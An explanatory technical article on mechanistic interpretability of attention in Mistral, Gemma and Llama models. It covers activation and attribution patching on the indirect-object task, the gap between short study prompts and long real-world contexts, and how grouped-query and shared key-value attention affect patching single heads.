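# Long-context attention in Mistral, Gemma and Llama models, and what interpretability studies on short prompts can say about it

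## How attention moves information, and how attribution methods trace it

Mistral, Gemma and Llama are families of language models from Mistral AI, Google and Meta. The companies publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the models and inspect their internals. A language model reads a text and predicts the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Recent models in these families accept texts of a hundred thousand tokens or more. Processing texts that long takes a lot of computation, so the designers have altered attention, the part of the network that moves information from one place in a text to another, to reduce it.

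Interpretability research tries to work out how such networks produce their outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace its "mechanistic" branch from early studies of image networks to analyses of single behaviours in small language models, and then to methods that by mid-2024 could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Much of this work is attribution, which assigns credit for an output to parts of the model or parts of the text. Most of the prompts were short, often a single sentence. Whether the results hold for the same kind of model when the prompt is a whole book depends on details of both attention and attribution.

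The running example is the prompt "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". The natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this prediction task indirect object identification, and it is among the most studied in interpretability.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word is one token and the comma is another, the example has fourteen tokens. "Mary" is at position 2, "John" at positions 4 and 10, and the final "to" at position 14.

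The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward network, or MLP, and both compute an update from the vector and add it back. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries what earlier layers added to later ones. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at position 14 into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

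MLPs work on each position separately, so only attention carries anything between positions. An attention block consists of several heads running in parallel. From the stream $x_i$ at position $i$, each head computes a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$, where the matrices come from training. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad j \le i,$$

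where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head then adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_jW_O$ to the stream at position $i$. The exponential form, called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one, so positions compete for a fixed amount of attention. Queries and keys settle where a head reads. Values and the output matrix $W_O$ settle what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable operations, a division that matters for nearly every method below.

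The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, nothing stored at "Mary" can reflect that John will be the giver. The model can detect the repeated name only at position 10 or later, and attention must then move that information to position 14.

The mask also reduces the computation needed to generate text. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when a new token arrives, so software stores them in a KV cache and computes only the new token's. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 64 numbers each, for a total of 18,432 numbers per token. For 100,000 tokens, a model of that shape would store about 1.8 billion numbers, some fifteen times its parameter count. Much of the redesign in newer models, such as letting several heads share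 one set of keys and values, is meant to shrink this cache.

### What patching a head measures

To measure how much a component contributes to an output, researchers need a number that the component can change. For the example, they usually use the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences in GPT-2 small. At that difference, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher probability in 99.3% of cases.

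Ablation, the crudest test, removes a head's output and measures how far the logit difference falls. Setting the output to zero is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never receive in normal operation. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name belongs in a given place, but not which name was repeated.

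Activation patching replaces a model component's output with its output from a specific other prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model). The second prompt could be "After Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a mango to", whose answer is "John".

1. Run the second prompt and save the output of the chosen head.
2. Run the original prompt and record its logit difference.
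3. Run the original again with the saved output in place of the head's own, let all later layers recompute, and record the logit difference once more.

The change between steps 2 and 3 is the head's effect. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of four heads together, using outputs from sentences that reversed the roles of the two names. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. Reversing only the information about where the repeated name first appeared gave a difference of −0.99, while reversing only the information about which name it was gave 1.77, so these heads mainly pass on the name's location.

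These results depend on the choice of second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching finds the components that handle the difference between the two prompts and misses those that handle only what the prompts share. The swap above changes both the identity and the position of the answer. If the second prompt had been "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a mango to", the answer would still change to "John", but it would be at position 2, the same position as "Mary" in the first prompt, so patching would miss a head that tracks only position.

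The direction of patching also matters, because putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If two heads can each do a job alone, removing either one doesn't change the behaviour, but restoring either one brings it back. If both heads are needed, removing either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. The choice of metric and of corruption can also change the result, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

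### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a refinement that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. This separates the head's direct effects from its effects through other heads. They found 26 heads in seven classes, which do the following in the mango sentence.

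| Class | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | Steer name movers away from "John" |
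| Name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | Push against the copied name |
| Backup name mover heads | final "to" | varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The four heads in the patching experiment above are the S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John).

The 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit was ablated. That is a good score, but it does not prove that the list of heads is complete. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A targeted search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 logits.

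Induction heads matter beyond this task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by two properties, tested on a repeated random sequence of tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Given A B … A, it promotes B. In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token preceded it, and the induction head uses that record to find the match. The induction heads' role in the mango sentence is unusual because the S-inhibition heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John", and the model does not go on to predict "went".

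*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports ablations in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B that support an essential role for induction heads in learning a task from a few examples. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a parallel set of heads that copy whole words. When they removed the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied verbatim.

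### Gradients, features and graphs

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which is manageable, but its MLPs have 36,864 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $a$ is a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt and $F$ the logit difference, the estimate is

$$F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{original}) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial a},$$

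and one backward pass supplies every gradient. The estimate assumes a straight line, and softmax is not straight. When a head already gives almost all its weight to one token, a small nudge changes nothing and the gradient is close to zero, even if a full swap would send the attention elsewhere.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that make important components look unimportant, and proposed fixes for both. Errors remain, but they follow some patterns. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found in a GPT-2 example that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On Gemma-2-9B, they measured a small share of neurons exactly and used the typical error in those neurons' estimates to correct the rest. On three tasks, including the indirect object task, this lowered the average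 error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

Heads and neurons are awkward units of analysis because each often takes part in many unrelated behaviours. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to find better units. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction error and activity in the list. The entries are called features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "first name after a title". A transcoder has the same form but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP.

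In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built attribution graphs on this idea. They replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoders whose features can write to all later layers. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the test cases. For a single prompt, they therefore add the remaining error back in so that the outputs match exactly, and they hold the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. The influence of one feature on another is then linear. Each edge in the graph equals the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature sum to its input. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

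For the mango sentence, such a graph would presumably run from features at "Mary" to the logit for "Mary", but not show why any head attended to position 2.

### Input attribution, and why the two can disagree

Input attribution aims to identify which tokens or passages of the prompt caused the answer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) sort the methods into families in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Gradient methods measure how sensitive the output is to each token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages that sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Perturbation methods delete or replace tokens and measure how the output changes. A third family tracks how attention mixes tokens from layer to layer. A contrastive version of any of these methods explains the preference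 for "Mary" over "John", so it avoids crediting tokens that only make a name likely at that point.

Attention weights are an unreliable measure of how much each input token contributed to a prediction, though early studies used them that way. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the experiments that discredited this practice, in which very different attention patterns could give the same prediction and removing a heavily attended token often changed little. Ferrando and colleagues note that more careful attribution methods often disagree with one another, and that deleting tokens can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training.

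Input and component attribution can also give different results when both are done well. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" flips the answer, so input attribution should give that token a high score. But the name mover heads, which write the answer, attend mainly to "Mary". The second "John" influences them through their queries, by way of the S-inhibition heads, so a map of what the name movers attend to would largely miss its effect.

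Redundancy has the opposite effect. "Mary" is a cause of the answer, but ablating the name movers that copy it barely lowers the logit difference, so the token gets full credit and the heads get very little. A position can also hold information about earlier tokens. The S-inhibition heads read position 10, which holds information about the location of a token at position 4. A reader can follow that by eye in a fourteen-token sentence, but across thousands of tokens and dozens of layers, the position a head reads may be weak evidence of which passage the information came from.

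Attribution can correctly trace where information came from without explaining why the model attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". Tracing the answer back to the earlier "Sally" is accurate, but it does not explain why the model attended to it.

### From 20 tokens to 100,000

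Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claims outside the distribution of prompts that a study used. Longer prompts can fall outside that distribution. Wang and colleagues made one small check of the effect of length. They patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with longer openings, keeping the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name fixed, and the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. This is mildly encouraging, but that distance would not stay fixed in a long document.

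The circuit depends on one name repeating and the other not, but a novel about Mary and John would repeat both names constantly. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the name that normally appears once ("Mary had a good day"), the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%.

Smaller changes than these can also matter. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the task prompt by prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found distinct circuits for different sentence formats. The circuits varied with the order of the names in GPT-2 and with minor wording in Pythia. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) offers evidence of stability, reporting related internal structure for the task in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2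 and Qwen2.5. This bears on whether a finding holds across models, though the prompts were still short sentences.

The attention formula gives a further reason for doubt. On average, the name movers put a weight of 0.59 on the correct name. If all the other tokens receive equal scores, the name needs a score about 2.9 higher than theirs to get that weight among 14 tokens, and about 11.9 higher among 100,000. With a lead of only 2.9, its weight among 100,000 tokens would fall to roughly 0.0002. Real scores are far from equal, and a trained model may well keep the scores of irrelevant tokens low enough for the head to go on working, but this has to be measured at the longer length.

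A finding from 20-token prompts applies to 100,000-token prompts only if the same parts of the model perform the same functions at both lengths.

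## The lengths that studies use and the lengths at which models run

The fourteen-token sentence about Mary and John is roughly as long as the prompts in many of the best-known circuit studies. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, say that researchers typically use short contexts and controlled tasks because these allow precise circuit analysis. The table gives the models, attention designs and prompt lengths behind some influential results. "Full" attention lets each token attend to every earlier token, and "mixed" means that some layers limit attention to a window of recent tokens. Lengths marked "about" are counts of typical prompts and may be off by a few tokens.

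| Subject | Models | Attention | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object circuit | GPT-2 small | Full | About 15 tokens |
| Induction heads | Models of one to three layers, and some larger ones | Full in the small models | About 100 tokens to identify the heads, 500 to measure in-context learning |
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL | Full | About 10 tokens |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Mixed in Gemma 2, full in the others | One sentence to one multiple-choice question |
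| Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs | An 18-layer model and Claude | Unpublished | Often tens of words or fewer |
| Public attribution graphs | Gemma 2 2B | Mixed | About 10 tokens |
| Indirect object task, longer version | OLMo-7B | Full | About 60 tokens |

The factual recall prompts are unfinished statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a 2025 test suite for methods that locate circuits, reuses the indirect object task and adds arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The last row comes from Draye and colleagues, who wrote wordier sentences to test OLMo-7B on what they call a longer-context version of the indirect object task. One sentence, about two friends who meet again after months without contact, has 55 words before the missing name, which is long for this literature.

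Attribution graphs cover so little text partly because interpreting them takes a lot of labour. When Anthropic presented Ameisen and colleagues' method, it estimated that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. It also wrote that the method would have to scale to thousands of words to cover modern models' chains of reasoning. Public tools now draw similar graphs for Gemma 2 2B, with "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" as a standard example. The evidence supports claims about short factual prompts of that kind, but few claims about other prompts.

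Some of Gemma 2's layers can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, but every prompt in the table is much shorter than that. Each token could therefore attend to all earlier ones, so the model was in effect running with full attention. The Gemma 2 circuit studies in the table don't show how the model behaves when the sliding window excludes earlier tokens.

### Context limits and actual requests

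GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 gives a limit of 128K tokens for the two smallest models and 256K for the three larger ones.

A model's accuracy can fall well before its input reaches the maximum length it accepts. The same card reports results on MRCR, a retrieval test in which the model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a context of 128K tokens. The largest Gemma 4 model averaged 66.4% and the smallest 19.1%, while Gemma 3 27B, the largest model of the previous generation, scored 13.5%. Although the weaker models accept 128K tokens, they show little successful retrieval of this kind at that length for interpretability studies to explain.

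Most requests are far shorter than the limits. The average prompt on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 by late 2025, according to the company's *State of AI* (2026). Programming accounts for most of the growth. Requests about code routinely exceed 20,000 tokens, while prompts in the other categories stayed short and changed little. Prompts to open models may have grown less, because more than half of those models' tokens on OpenRouter went to roleplay and only 15% to 20% to programming. The data exclude models that people run on their own machines, which is common for small models such as the smaller Gemmas.

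A second dataset gives almost the same average. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests, made from April 2025 to April 2026, to a platform that hosts open models and customers' own variants. Dividing the token totals by the number of requests gives an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, and the very long prompts raise the average, so the typical request is probably shorter. Over the year, inputs became longer and outputs shorter.

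The average request is therefore about 400 times as long as the mango sentence, and even requests at the short end of the range are several times as long. The average request is also longer than Gemma 2's window and far longer than Gemma 4's windows of 512 or 1,024 tokens. Sliding windows therefore affect everyday use, and researchers could study many of their effects at 5,000 or 10,000 tokens, far below the supported limit.

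Very long contexts are routine in agents, which are programs that let a model call tools, such as a file editor, repeatedly and add each result to the context before the next call. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, from 43 developers. At the median call to the model, it reread 126,180 tokens of earlier context in Claude Code and 115,584 in Codex, then received fewer than 900 new tokens and wrote about 200. In Claude Code, the model reread more than 918,000 tokens in one call out of a hundred.

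These medians count model calls, so long sessions weigh heavily in them. The median session contained a single request from the user. Figures counted by session are lower. *TraceDance* (2026) reports an average context at the final turn of 62,309 tokens for Claude Code and about 43,000 for OpenClaw, another agent. Both sets of figures are better evidence of how much context coding agents need than of how people use Mistral, Gemma or Llama. Zhu and colleagues' sessions ran on Claude and GPT models, and the developers were recording their own daily work.

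Long agent contexts also differ in content from the sentences in circuit studies. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a production session in which nearly all the input at the first step was system messages, such as tool descriptions and standing instructions. By step 261, the history of the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results made up 84.3% of the input, and the model read 166,721 tokens and wrote 151. Agents limit this growth by compaction, in which a model replaces the context with a summary. Across 3,170 compactions in the same data, the model read an average of 176,000 tokens per compaction, and nearly every summary cut the context by more than 70%.

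Once compaction has replaced a tool result with a summary, an input attribution method that uses only the current prompt cannot trace an answer back to the original text. The history probably also repeats the same file names and commands many times, which could cause the same trouble that repeated names cause for the indirect object circuit.

### What it would mean for a finding to carry over

Suppose a study identifies a name mover head in short sentences, and someone asks whether the finding holds in a 100,000-token document. They could mean any of the following.

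- **The same component.** The head that copies "Mary" in the short sentence also copies the name in the long document.
- **The same function.** Some head attends to the right name and copies it, though perhaps a different head.
- **The same effect size.** Patching the head changes the logit difference by about as much at both lengths.
- **The same explanation at a coarser level.** The model still detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one, whatever the heads involved.

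If the name mover heads failed at long range and the backup heads took over, the coarse explanation would still hold even though the original heads no longer contributed. A head could also keep attending mainly to the right name but with a much lower weight, in which case it would keep its function but lose most of its effect.

How much this matters depends on how the explanation will be used. An engineer who wants to monitor or edit one head needs that head to have the same function and a similar effect at the lengths where the model runs. The coarse explanation is enough for a researcher who wants to know how a model tracks people in a story.

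Researchers have discussed the same problem mainly for transfer between models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways components of two models might correspond. The components may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

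Trott tested the framework on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. This attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps across the runs, or roughly two billion tokens. The larger models developed it earlier and more strongly. The layer in which it appeared varied much more than the timing, so a claim about timing would generalize across these models better than a claim about layer.

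Lengthening the prompt doesn't change a model's depth, training history or weights. The open questions are whether a head still performs the same function and interacts with the same other components. Trott mentions that prompts might be another source of variation but doesn't develop the idea. The case study doesn't test the effect of length, because it measured attention one sentence at a time. It also measured only where heads attend, which Trott treats as necessary but insufficient evidence of what they do.

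Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, offers a way to put a number on whether two circuits are the same. Instead of listing which connections belong to a circuit, Sun gives every connection $e$ between components a score,

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that connection ablated, $L$ measures performance, and the average runs over inputs $x$ with correct answers $y$. To compare two versions of a task, Sun ranks all the connections by score in each version and computes the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical.

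Sun applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, which has over 79,000 such connections. The two numbers had between one and eight digits each, giving 64 versions of the task. Using a correlation of 0.6 as the threshold for "the same", Sun grouped the versions into about five families. One contained problems whose numbers had equally many digits, and others contained problems with a longer first or a longer second number, so adding two six-digit numbers was in a different family from adding a six-digit and a seven-digit number. Swapping the lengths of the two numbers also sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

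This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from short prompts, because the circuits changed even though the longest prompts were probably only around a hundred tokens, including three worked examples. But it is less direct evidence about context length than it seems, because more digits make an addition problem harder, whereas a long document in front of the mango sentence leaves the problem unchanged. The number of families also depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there was only one, which suggests that all the sums share a core of components, and as the threshold approached 1 each version became its own family.

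The method could be used across context lengths with little change. Researchers could score the connections at 20 tokens and again at 20,000, then correlate the two rankings. The correlation would not show whether effect sizes had changed, because the rankings would stay the same even if every score halved at the longer length.

### The case for short prompts

The strongest reason to use short prompts is that they are easier to control. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the answer without changing the rest of the prompt. The two sentences also line up token for token, so a researcher can patch position 10 of one into position 10 of the other and interpret the effect. In a novel that mentions both people hundreds of times, changing one mention may do nothing because the others still provide the information, and changing them all alters far more than one fact.

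Long prompts also take more computation to study. With $n$ tokens, a full-attention head computes $n(n+1)/2$ attention weights, which is 105 for the fourteen-token mango sentence and about five billion for 100,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues averaged their logit difference over 100,000 sentences. At fourteen tokens each, those sentences contain about as much text as fourteen prompts of 100,000 tokens, which would make a poor sample. Even on short prompts, Draye and colleagues needed several hours per attribution graph to work out which heads carried the connections in ordinary GPT-2.

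Studying short prompts first also makes sense, because a model that answers questions about a long document presumably uses many of the operations it uses on a single sentence, and researchers can identify those operations more reliably in a short prompt. Findings about a head that attends to the preceding token are more likely to carry over to long documents, since that token is always one position away. There is more reason to retest a name mover head, because the name it attends to may be ten or 50,000 tokens back, with any number of other names in between.

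But short prompts are well controlled partly because they leave out the conditions found in long contexts. They contain few competing tokens and no long distances between tokens, and most fit inside the attention window of every local layer. A head that contributes only when the relevant passage is far away will appear inactive in a fourteen-token sentence, and ablating it there will wrongly suggest that it has no function.

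One compromise is to put the same unrelated text in front of both sentences of a pair. The prompts still differ only where the sentences do, and the researcher can make the context as long as needed. This also takes less computation than the five billion weights suggest, because software can reuse the shared text's KV cache and rerun only the last fourteen tokens for each patch. However, unrelated text competes less with the names than a real document about the same people would, so a head that passes this test could still fail in the novel.

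Draye and colleagues ran one test with a longer context, 8,192 tokens, on a Llama 3.2 1B model, but they measured whether the model retrieved the right information and did not trace its circuits. They write that a full investigation of interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens "remains an open challenge for the field".

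## Grouped-query attention and the meaning of a single head

Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads computes its own queries, keys and values, so researchers can treat the heads as separate units. Most recent open models use grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing shrinks the KV cache, but "one head" can then mean more than one thing, and the result of an attribution study can depend on which meaning the researcher chose.

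### Sharing keys and values

Suppose a layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{kv}$ key-value heads, numbered from zero. Each key-value head then serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ query heads, and query head $i$ computes

$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor},$$

where the brackets around $i/r$ mean rounding down and the causal mask applies as before. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads per layer, so $r = 4$. Heads 0 to 3 share key-value head 0, heads 4 to 7 share key-value head 1, and so on. With $r = 1$ the formula describes GPT-2's ordinary multi-head attention.

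Each query head has its own query matrix and its own part of the output matrix, so the four heads in a group can attend to different tokens and write what they read into the residual stream in different directions. But if all four attend to "Mary", they read the same 128-dimensional value vector at that token.

*Virtual Head Attention* (2026) gives the cache size as $4n_{kv}d$ bytes per token and layer, since a key and a value each have $d$ numbers and each number takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. For Llama 3.1 8B that is $4 \times 8 \times 128 = 4{,}096$ bytes. Across 32 layers, the total is 128 KiB per token, or 16 GiB at 131,072 tokens, which is roughly the size of the model's weights. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would take 64 GiB. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives 137 GB for a million tokens in Llama-3-8B, which has the same shape,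 and the formula gives the same result if a million means $2^{20}$.

Sharing keys and values saves memory but does not reduce attention computation. Each stored key is still compared with $r$ queries from each token that attends to it, so a layer computes $hn(n+1)/2$ query-key products for $n$ tokens regardless of $r$, as *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) shows. Llama 3.1 8B still has 32 attention patterns per layer for a researcher to interpret.

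Developers have chosen quite different ratios. In Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open model released in August 2026, 16 query heads share each key-value head, which cuts the cache by a factor of 16 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The ratio can also vary within a model. Gemma 4 31B has 16 key-value heads in its local layers and four in its global layers (Raschka, *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*).

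| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, local layers | 32 | 16 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, global layers | 32 | 4 | 8 |

### Gemma 4's shared keys and values

Three of the five Gemma 4 models (12B, 26B-A4B and 31B) go a step further in their global layers and derive the value and the key from the same projection. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, writes out the computation. For an input $x$,

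$$v = \text{RMSNorm}(W_k x), \qquad k = \text{RoPE}_p(w \odot v).$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, $w$ is a learned weight for each coordinate, and $\text{RoPE}_p$ rotates a quarter of the coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. There is no value matrix.

In the 31B model, a key and a value in these layers have 512 numbers each. The 384 key coordinates that don't rotate are the value's coordinates times fixed weights, so software can store 640 numbers instead of 1,024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this 37.5% saving. The open serving software that Bainsla checked still stored a full key and a full value.

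Elhage and colleagues built their framework on the division between where a head reads and what it copies. The shared projection weakens that division for attribution. In these layers, an edit to $W_k$ that redirects a head's attention also changes what the head copies. Researchers can still patch a stored key without changing the value. But the key determines the value (provided no weight in $w$ is zero), so the model could never produce a key from one prompt with a value from another. In an ordinary head, some input could in principle produce that pair.

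The two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, keep their value matrices and save memory by reusing keys and values from earlier layers. In E2B, 20 of the 35 layers do this, and in E4B, 18 of the 42 do. Patching one of the reused keys can therefore alter attention in several layers.

### Patching a head, a key or a group

Take the mango sentence in a model with four query heads per key-value head, and suppose that query head 5 copies "Mary" into the output. It belongs to key-value head 1, along with query heads 4, 6 and 7. A researcher who wants to test "the head" has at least these options:

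| What the researcher replaces | Immediate effect |
|---|---|
| Output of query head 5 | Only head 5's contribution changes |
| Shared key at "Mary" | All four heads may attend more or less to "Mary", but the content stored there stays the same |
| Shared value at "Mary" | All four heads attend as before, but read something different at "Mary" |
| Outputs of heads 4 to 7 | All four contributions change, including any part that came from their queries |

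Setting the shared value to zero at every position has the same effect as ablating the whole group, because all four heads then output zero. Setting the shared key to zero at every position makes all the attention scores equal, so each of the four heads outputs a plain average of the values at the positions it can attend to. Patching in keys and values from another prompt keeps the original queries, whereas patching in the four heads' outputs from that prompt also brings in the effects of its queries.

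*QK-Wanda* (2026), a method for deleting unimportant weights, scores a key weight by summing over the whole group of query heads that share it. It does this because deleting a key weight changes every head in the group, while deleting a query weight changes only one.

Gradient-based estimates also sum over the group. If $s^{(i)}_{jm}$ is the score that query head $i$ at position $j$ gives to position $m$, the gradient of the logit difference $F$ at the shared key $k_m$ is

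$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial k_m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i \in \text{group}} \sum_{j \ge m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial s^{(i)}_{jm}}\, q^{(i)}_j.$$

If a group contained both a name mover head and a negative name mover head, their terms could largely cancel. Attribution patching would then give the shared key a score near zero even though both heads depended on it.

The choice of intervention made a practical difference in *A Implies B* (2024), a circuit study of Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models. Each prompt contained a few worked examples followed by a small logic problem. A typical problem consisted of the rules "A or B implies C. D implies E.", the truth values of A, B and D, and a question about the truth value of C.

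The researchers looked for heads that depend on the question by changing which variable the question asked about and patching Mistral's query heads one at a time. Heads 24 to 27 in layer 9, which share a key-value head, each had a modest effect at most. Patching all four together had a large effect, probably because the heads do similar work and the other three can outweigh a single patched one. After looking at the attention patterns, they added heads 25 and 26 to the circuit.

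Patching keys revealed another group of query heads. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer, and patched only the keys within the rules. As expected, the model predicted the answer less well when the keys belonged to heads already in the circuit. Its predictions also worsened when the keys belonged to a key-value head in layer 15 whose query heads, 20 to 23, had shown no notable effect in the earlier test. Those query heads also locate the relevant rule, though less accurately.

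In a third experiment, the researchers flipped the truth values of A and B. Only one patched key had a large effect, scoring 0.34 on a scale where 1 means the model fully switches to the other answer. Heads 12 to 15 in layer 16 share that key, so the experiment can't measure how much each one contributed. Single-head patching had pointed to heads 12 and 14.

The final circuit has 14 of Mistral's 1,024 query heads. It preserved 98% of the logit difference when the researchers fixed every other head to its output from the altered prompt. The circuit omits heads 20 to 23 of layer 15, so the model evidently works without their response to the question. A study would have missed those heads if it had patched only query heads, and could have overstated their importance if it had patched only keys.

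### How common tools expand shared heads

Interpretability software can hide the difference between these interventions. TransformerLens, a widely used library, lets researchers read and replace activations at named points called hooks. *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) shows that the library keeps one key and one value per key-value head at the hooks, and copies them to the query heads only when it computes scores and outputs. Replacing one entry at the key hook in Llama 3.1 8B therefore changes the attention patterns of four query heads.

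The TransformerLens option `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` copies the shared keys before the hooks, so a researcher can patch the key for one query head without changing the rest of its group. The option is off by default in *HookedTransformerConfig*. Such a patch isolates a single head, but it also creates a state that the original model can't reach, because heads that normally share a key receive different ones.

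The default makes it easy to patch the wrong key. Query head 5 uses the key at entry 1 of the hook, while entry 5 belongs to heads 20 to 23. Code written for GPT-2 that uses the query head's number to index both the query and the key would patch an unrelated group for heads 1 to 7, without any error message. The library also returns the key weights as 32 matrices per layer, of which only eight are distinct, so comparing heads by their key weights would find perfect matches that are due only to the copying.

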